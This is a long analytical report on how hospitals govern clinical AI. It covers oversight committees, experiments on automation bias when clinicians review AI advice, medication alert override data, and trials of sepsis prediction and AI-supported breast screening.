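Ethics committees tend to write more general principles, so more depends on how the grading model applies them. Suppose the principle is "respect the patient's autonomy", and a patient with arthritis wants to stop taking methotrexate because of nausea. One answer explains how to stop, and another explains the risks and suggests talking to the doctor first. Either could count as respecting autonomy. The committee would have approved the principle's wording, but how the grading model applies it would determine what the trained model learns. Committee members could check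 this by judging a sample of the same answer pairs without seeing the grading model's choices.

### Limits on patients, tasks and data

Limits need less interpretation. A committee can set the threshold at which a risk score becomes an alert, or bar a system from certain patients or tasks. Barring it from children's wards, for example, protects children from a model that nobody has tested on them. But the developer then receives no corrections from those wards, so the model is unlikely to become ready for use there without a separate test.

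The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences asks vendors of language models to guarantee by contract that they will not retrain their general models on its inputs, according to TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance*. This protects patients' information, but if the inputs include clinicians' corrections, it also prevents those corrections from improving the vendor's general model. A hospital that wants both privacy and feedback could negotiate a separate way to send corrections that contain no patient details.

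### How many hospitals have a committee

The best American figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association (AHA) sends to hospitals' chief executives. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2024 answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. That year, 51% of the general hospitals surveyed responded. The researchers work for the federal health-technology office that funded the survey.

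In that year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of these, 66% (about 47% of all hospitals) had a committee or task force specifically for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one party responsible for evaluation.

| Check on predictive AI | Hospitals that check at least some models | Hospitals that check all or most models |
|---|---|---|
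| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The share that checked all or most models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. Most of the hospitals that did not report a check seem to have answered "don't know" rather than "none", including 21% on the question about bias. The respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer. Someone else may have run the test, but a result the respondent has never heard of probably has little influence on whether the model stays in use.

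Reports of "local" testing can also include tests done at other hospitals. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked about tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small rural hospital could answer yes because a large city hospital in the same group had tested the model on its own patients. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but this cannot correct for any tendency among hospitals with weak oversight to ignore the survey.

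*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024, most often to draft notes from recorded consultations. The figures on testing concern only predictive AI. A committee can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but a drafted note has no such outcome, so somebody has to compare it with the recording or ask the clinician.

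Smaller surveys give some idea of the practical obstacles. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey of executives at 27 health systems by the research firm KLAS and a centre at UPMC, a large hospital group. Although 92% tested AI before deploying it, only 12 systems (44%) had a dedicated test environment. Only one called its AI strategy advanced. Because the sample is small, the true share with a test environment could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%. TechTarget cites a survey of 351 organisations in which 59% had a role or office for AI governance. The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, sells help with AI governance, and a "role" can be one employee, so the figure is not comparable with the 66% that had a committee.

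### Three ways to organise oversight

*From Principles to Practice* proposes how a hospital should oversee AI, based on documents, interviews and a review of earlier frameworks. It appears to be part of a project led by Macquarie University in Sydney. The university's *Ensuring safe and responsible use of AI in healthcare* lists two Australian health services among the sponsors. The study's supplement, *AI healthcare governance framework*, sets out three forms of oversight.

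- A dedicated committee reviews every AI proposal, with specialist advisers and a group for daily operations. The framework recommends this for hospitals with experienced digital staff and stable funding.
- An existing committee, such as one for digital health or patient safety, takes on AI as an extra duty and sends its recommendations to a body with the final say.
- A coordinator sends parts of each proposal to the departments that already handle legal, technical and clinical risks. This suits hospitals that cannot staff a separate committee.

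Dividing the work among departments is inexpensive, but each one may approve its own part while nobody examines risks that fall outside every department's responsibilities. The framework lists bias, patient consent and monitoring after a system is introduced as common gaps. It therefore calls for the coordinator to record each gap and seek outside advice if necessary.

Large organisations also spread oversight across committees. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, added responsibility for AI to the charter of every existing board committee, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, a report on a conference of hospital leaders. Under the framework, hospitals with dedicated committees are expected to spread oversight this way as their staff gain experience.

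There is little evidence on which form works best. The researchers tried their checklist in workshops and on example tools, which can show that staff can use it but not that it makes patients safer. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* reviewed 77 frameworks and found that only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Nobody had evaluated any of the 77 for effectiveness.

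### What committees have stopped

Records of refusals at least show that some committees use their power. CommonSpirit Health, an American system with 150 hospitals, was renegotiating a contract for an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from a consultation. Its governance committee dropped the vendor, which could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. The committee has 25 members from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the office responsible for the organisation's mission. It has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, while 260 tools are active. AHA quotes CommonSpirit's chief information officer as the source of this account, and he has an interest in presenting the committee as effective.

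If all 260 tools had passed through the committee, it would have rejected about 6% of proposals. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some tools may be older than the committee and staff may drop weak proposals before a vote. The count also doesn't show whether the rejections were right, because the hospital never runs the rejected tools. The scribe decision was about data rights, not the quality of the notes, so it would be a misleading label for a model learning to write them.

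Refusals can also come after a system is running. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, by Tian, Zhao and colleagues, reports that staff at a Chinese teaching hospital temporarily suspended one AI-supported clinical pathway until they had clarified who had the authority to update it. Several of the researchers work at the hospital, and the team based its account on the hospital's own documents. These are better evidence that the suspension happened than that it prevented harm.

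Developers' advisory councils, such as the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, have less power. In 2019, Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022, a majority of the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon publicly announced plans to develop such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project only after public criticism.

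### Speed and control after approval

Critics object that committees are too slow for software that changes every few months. Joseph Sanford, who leads clinical informatics at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, told TechTarget that a policy is outdated the moment it gets through committee. The university's main AI committee meets quarterly, although its subcommittees meet as often as weekly. Intermountain aims to decide within 30 days of receiving an idea. Although this is only a target, it suggests that committees are slow partly because of how they choose to schedule their work.

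The lack of control between meetings seems the more serious weakness. *AI healthcare governance framework* suggests reviewing high-risk tools three, six and 12 months after introduction and yearly after that. A tool that checks 1,000 orders a day would process about 180,000 between the second and third reviews. The framework also calls for an earlier review after an incident, a fall in accuracy or a major update, but this depends on somebody noticing the problem.

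At Intermountain, a nurse's note mentioned housekeeping staff preparing a room for the next patient, but an AI summary stated that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A committee that meets every month or quarter could not catch such an error in time, but a nurse who knows the patient might catch it at once.

A committee can make up for some of this by deciding in advance what should happen between meetings. It could name a person on duty who may switch a tool off, and set an error rate at which the hospital must return to checking every output. It could also require the vendor to announce each update before installing it, so that the hospital can repeat its tests. If a tool is switched off, the committee would review the evidence and decide whether the tool may resume.

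## Experiments: how reviewers respond to AI advice

A committee that meets every few months depends on staff to catch a system's mistakes between meetings. Researchers test how reliably reviewers catch such mistakes by giving them cases with known answers, some with a machine's advice and some without, and making some of the advice wrong. Reviewers who do worse with wrong advice than with none show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when checking it themselves would have revealed the error.

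The cases without advice provide a baseline. If pharmacists working alone miss 40% of a certain kind of error, and still miss 40% when software has approved the order, the software has not made them worse at catching that kind of error.

Overall accuracy can hide automation bias. Suppose software is right about 980 of 1,000 orders and a pharmacist working alone is right about 950. A pharmacist who accepts all of the software's advice scores 98%, compared with 95% alone, but catches none of the software's 20 errors. A hospital that keeps pharmacists to catch those errors needs to know the share of wrong advice they reject, which is zero in this example. It also needs to know the share of right advice they accept, because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every error.

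### Pharmacists checking pills

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 American pharmacists compare photographs of filled vials with a reference picture of the prescribed pill. Each pharmacist accepted or rejected 100 vials with AI help and 100 without, and the order of the two blocks was random.

Half of the pharmacists saw a "black-box" display, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half saw an "uncertainty-aware" display, which added a histogram of the probability the model assigned to its identification. Pharmacists in Lester's earlier focus groups had asked for such probabilities.

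The model normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly. The researchers included enough of its failures to lower this to 79%, so that every participant would see many errors. The advice was right for 82 of the 100 vials, because in three cases the vial contained the wrong pill and the model misidentified it but still advised rejecting it.

| Vial and advice | Vials per pharmacist | Correct decisions, no help | Correct decisions, black-box | Correct decisions, uncertainty-aware |
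|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All vials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The black-box group had the highest overall accuracy but rejected the smallest share of wrong advice, 81% compared with 86% for the uncertainty-aware group. Without help, pharmacists would have been correct about 93% of the time on the same mix of right and wrong pills.

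Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects patients from the most dangerous advice, which is to approve a wrong pill, but the evidence for this is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so each group made 30 of these decisions, and the scores of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions. The result for right pills that the AI rejected is more reliable because it is based on 240 decisions per group.

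The researchers also suggest that the histogram made pharmacists warier of every vial. The results fit this only for the vials that the AI approved. Among those, the uncertainty-aware group, which saw the histogram, rejected 5.9% of the right pills, compared with 0.8% for the black-box group. Among the vials that the AI rejected, the uncertainty-aware group did better on both right and wrong pills.

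The uncertainty-aware group was faster than the black-box group in all four situations. It averaged 5.41 seconds against 6.33 when the AI rightly rejected a pill, and 7.61 against 9.28 when the AI wrongly rejected one. When the AI advised accepting, the averages were 4.82 against 5.08 seconds in one situation and 5.80 against 7.72 in the other. Compared with working alone, the black-box display never saved time, while the histogram saved time except when the AI wrongly rejected a pill.

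Comparisons with unaided work are less certain than those between the two displays, because participants checked different vials when they worked without help. The groups were also small and differed in average age, which was 43 in the black-box group and 36 in the other.

### Physicians editing drafted messages

A pharmacist can check a pill in seconds by comparing two pictures on a screen, but a physician checking a drafted reply to a patient has to think through the medical problem again. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,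 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

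Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit therefore does not show that the physician found the error.

Only five of the 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the child didn't mention the emergency. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. All the physicians worked from drafts, however, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the same danger when writing their own reply.

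### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

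Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the partly faulty set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group given faulty advice had a share of correct diagnoses nearly 29 percentage points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of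 the gap comes from the help that group received.

### Earlier experiments with radiologists

Researchers found the same weakness in radiologists before language models became common in clinics. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists also saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The rating was right for the first 10 images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

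*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists the results by experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch had expected AI advice to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised by its effect on the most experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a release from the Radiological Society of North America.

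The pharmacists were far better at resisting wrong advice, probably because they could check whether a pill matched its picture, whereas two neighbouring BI-RADS categories can both seem reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

Later studies support the finding that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both cases. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to automation bias, especially given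 the mammography results.

### Explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers see that a model's advice is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* reports that 457 clinicians judged six written cases using a model's advice, with or without explanations. Some of the advice came from a deliberately biased model, and the explanations did not protect the clinicians from it.

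Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The format of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, whereas a list may look thorough without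 giving any reasons to check.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Another remedy is to show reviewers how far to trust each piece of advice. The pharmacists' histogram showed the model's own uncertainty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead used ratings from other language models. They randomised 72 physicians trained in AI use, who diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.

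The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the trial measured the quality of decisions and compared physicians with and without the cues. The trial tested the two cues together, though, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

The light may also work less well on natural errors. The three rating models had not made the planted errors, so they could probably detect many of them, but a mistake that all the models share would get a green light.

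### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. An August 2026 study led by Orson Xu examined the order of human and AI answers with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. But they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, particularly if it came with an explanation.

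Other studies have had mixed results on whether the delay improves decisions. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians who received advice after making their own diagnosis engaged with it more deeply and were more accurate. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds. Both results make sense if deciding first makes people less responsive to all advice. Deciding first would then help when the advice is often wrong and hurt when it is usually more accurate than the reviewer.

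Kim and colleagues tested a compromise on 50 pharmacists, using the same pill-checking task. The system responded only when the AI's result differed from the pharmacist's decision, and then prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change that decision. The study measured trust, not accuracy. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a pharmacist who had accepted a correct pill, trust fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 when the wrong advice was visible from the start.

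This design made the AI look worse than it would in a pharmacy. Excluding extreme trust ratings, the AI challenged the pharmacists 1,031 times and was wrong 837 times (81%), because the researchers had again lowered its accuracy to about 79%. The pharmacists' first decisions were wrong about 5% of the time. With the same pharmacists and its normal accuracy of 98.5%, the AI would make about 63 challenges per 1,000 vials and be right in about 49 of them, so pharmacists might welcome the interruptions.

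### Training and planted errors

The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't prevent automation bias. It can't show whether the training reduced the bias, since every participant had taken the course. Training may still help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they have learned how to use them.

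In daily work, a pharmacist who accepts a wrong pill seldom hears about it, so misplaced trust can last for years. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists learned after every vial whether they and the AI had been right. Their trust fell by an average of 16 points after an AI error and rose by only 3 after a success. Weber and Taneja recommend planted test cases, which they call seeded checks. A planted error followed by prompt feedback might also lower trust, but Kim and colleagues did not examine whether pharmacists with less trust caught more errors.

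Planted errors also let a hospital measure how often a pharmacist rejects wrong advice, which overall accuracy does not show. If that share is about 80%, the hospital needs roughly 60 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which would take six weeks at ten a week. The hospital would also need a dependable way to stop every planted error before it reached a patient.

Any measure that makes reviewers more wary of AI advice can also make them reject good advice. A later article in Medical Economics describes research in which a human double-check made results significantly worse on tasks where AI alone outperformed people. A hospital should therefore judge such a measure by how it changes reviewers' responses to both right and wrong advice, weighted by how often each occurs.

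### From test sessions to daily work

The experiments may underestimate automation bias for two reasons. First, they contain far more errors than most reviewers would meet. Advice was wrong for 18 of 100 vials, 4 of 18 messages and 3 of 6 diagnoses. Seeing an error every few minutes gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, but someone using the pill model at its normal accuracy might approve dozens of vials between errors. Second, the sessions were short. The pharmacists' visit lasted about an hour and did not reproduce a queue of customers or the end of a long shift.

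Other features could exaggerate it. No patient would suffer from a mistake, and a physician with only a written case can't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Clinicians at work can also ignore the software. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was similarly low in other pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. This suggests that clinicians at work are more careful than the 20 physicians were, although those physicians often edited a draft without removing its error.

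The experiments are more useful for showing that automation bias exists, and which conditions increase it, than for predicting how many errors a hospital's staff will miss. Hospital records of how staff respond to alerts reflect habits that take months to form, but they seldom include the right answer for each case.

### Accepted and corrected outputs as labels

An accepted output is a reliable label only if the reviewer checked it carefully. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reported in 2024 that 7.1% of GPT-4's draft replies could put a patient at risk if nobody edited them. If physicians missed two thirds of those, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 4.7% of all drafts could still put a patient at risk when sent. A developer who trained on the sent messages would have labels only slightly better than the model's drafts.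 Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but physicians may then check less carefully.

Acceptance is more informative for pills. Suppose a pharmacy fills nearly all of 1,000 vials correctly, and the AI wrongly rejects 15 correctly filled vials. If pharmacists behaved as in the trial, the black-box group would follow the wrong advice about three times and the uncertainty-aware group about twice.

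When the AI is usually right, corrections are less trustworthy than they seem. In the same 1,000 vials, the black-box group would overrule the AI about 20 times, rightly in 12 cases and wrongly in 8. The uncertainty-aware group would overrule it about 71 times, rightly in only 13. The uncertainty-aware display helped pharmacists resist wrong advice, but it would give the developer much worse correction labels. A second pharmacist could recheck all 71 vials with little work, whereas rechecking the 929 acceptances to find two errors would take far more.

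The errors that reviewers miss are also likely to follow a pattern, unlike scattered errors, which partly cancel out in retraining. In Kim and colleagues' test set, 93% of the AI's mistakes confused pills of the same colour and shape, which are also the pills a person is most likely to confuse.

As with overrides, the reason for a change affects its value as a label. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, looked at an AI's output and then revised their ratings if they wished. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A rating changed for the first reason is a second human judgment of the image, but one changed out of trust mostly repeats the AI's output, and a developer should not count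 it as independent confirmation.

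## Field records and trials: clinicians overseeing automated systems

When a doctor orders a drug that clashes with a recorded allergy, another drug or a dose limit, the hospital's software shows an alert. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. Hospitals have logged these responses for more than two decades.

### How often doctors override medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Two later reviews pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90%, while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction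 Alert Acceptance*, found 80%. Rates in the 2025 review ranged from 55% to 96%, so neither average is a good estimate for a particular hospital.

At the two hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinical decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts, and 37.7% had no recorded reason for the override.

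In many studies, pharmacists or doctors read the charts afterwards and judged whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues give these ranges:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

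Raters within each study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but each team wrote its own criteria, so some of the spread between studies probably comes from the criteria rather than from the doctors.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, reviewers judged 68% of 496 alert overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the share of inappropriate overrides among all prescribers may be lower.

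Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. These findings don't establish how much harm the alerts prevent. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight controlled studies in a search up to the end of 2024 and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

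### What an override can mean

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care. The problem is often the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt for doctors to verify a patient's home medicines that also appears if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant.

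A doctor may also know something that the record omits, like the cancer diagnosis in the methotrexate example. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* notes that many appropriate overrides happen for this reason.

A doctor who overrides an alert may not have read it. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. It is hard to tell from the stated reason whether the doctor read the alert. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, and a doctor can select it whether or not they intend to monitor the patient.

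A second reviewer can find some of the mistakes. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, hospital pharmacists reviewed overrides of the most severe interaction alerts. They made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. The 3.2% is far below the 32% of overrides judged inappropriate in the primary care study, but the pharmacists were deciding whether to intervene, a stricter test than whether an override met a set of criteria.

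Clinicians' responses to an alert also depend on how hard the software makes it to refuse. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how many prescriptions a Chinese hospital's alerts stopped at each severity level.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
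| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The mandatory alerts concerned more serious problems, so doctors may have agreed with them more often. But a developer can't treat the 97% as agreement if doctors had little choice.

### Removing low-value alerts

A few rules can produce a large share of the alerts. In the hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, combining two types of anticoagulant triggered half of the 38,409 severe alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period, so some of these patients had probably just switched from one drug to the other.

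The best evidence on cutting alerts comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which adopted new software at different times. The software warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk for intensive care patients, and use of those combinations fell by 12%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when a risky combination was unavoidable, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

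The override rate is a bad measure of whether removing useless alerts has helped. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 useless ones that they always overrode. Doctors now override 400 of the remaining 500, so the rate falls only from 90% to 80%, even though they get half as many alerts and lose no useful ones. This may be partly why the 2024 review found high override rates even at hospitals that had cut their alerts substantially.

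### Learning from overrides and comments

A developer can train a model to predict which alerts doctors will override, then hide those alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes a model intended to reduce the burden of alerts. The risk is that a model trained on overrides also learns from the mistaken ones. If doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts and 240 of those overrides are mistakes, a model that predicts overrides perfectly will hide all 800 alerts, including the 240 that doctors should have heeded. As with any withheld recommendation, no later feedback would reveal these errors.

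Facts about the patient are a safer label than the doctor's response to an alert. The study of false-positive allergy alerts uses records showing that a patient has tolerated a drug. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without a reaction, the alert is probably wrong, whether or not the doctor overrode it.

Clinicians' comments on the alerts they override can give reasons that a menu of standard answers leaves out. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise such comments. If ten clinicians commented that a patient was already under a specialist's care, that would suggest adding that condition to the rule. Clinicians who comment may not be typical, so someone should check the proposed change against a sample of overrides without comments.

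The same hospital has a ten-step process, called Clickbusters, in which staff examine an alert's data and the clinical evidence, discuss changes with the people affected and test the changes. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes asking ChatGPT to improve seven alerts that had already been through this process, which gave the researchers human suggestions for comparison. The language model proposes a new rule and people decide whether to adopt it, so a wrong suggestion is easier to catch than a mistake by a model that silently hides alerts.

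### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, requires fast treatment, so an alert is valuable only if it comes before clinicians recognise the condition themselves. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

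Epic released a revised model in 2022. In a 2024 study, Kamran and colleagues found that the Epic model did little or no better than chance when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. Scores from later in the stay looked much better, probably because they drew on clinicians' actions, such as ordering tests or drugs. A model can therefore appear to predict a diagnosis when its scores partly reflect what a doctor has already suspected and acted on.

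Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, TREWS, and tested it at five hospitals. It identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In 2022, Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

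This doesn't show that prompt confirmation saved lives, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Suppose half of the patients have obvious sepsis and a 12% risk of death, while the other half have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, mortality would be 14.7% in the confirmed group and 18.0% in the other, a difference of 3.3 points, even if confirmation had no effect.

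Adjustment can remove the effect of some cases being more confusing than others only if the record includes what made them confusing. Wards that respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways. Both groups had alerts, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without TREWS. A trial could test that by randomly choosing which wards or clinicians see the alerts.

The 82% for TREWS and the 33% for Epic's model are not directly comparable either, because the hospitals and definitions of sepsis differed. One of the 15 clinicians interviewed at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and could not recall it ever revealing a new case.

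### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, according to Lund University, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, an AI risk score determined whether a second did, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

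ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites the trial's earlier findings of a 44% lower reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. If ordinary screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% reduction leaves 112 readings per 100 women, so about 88 women had one reader and 12 had two.

Screening could detect more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main outcome was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results in January.

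| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

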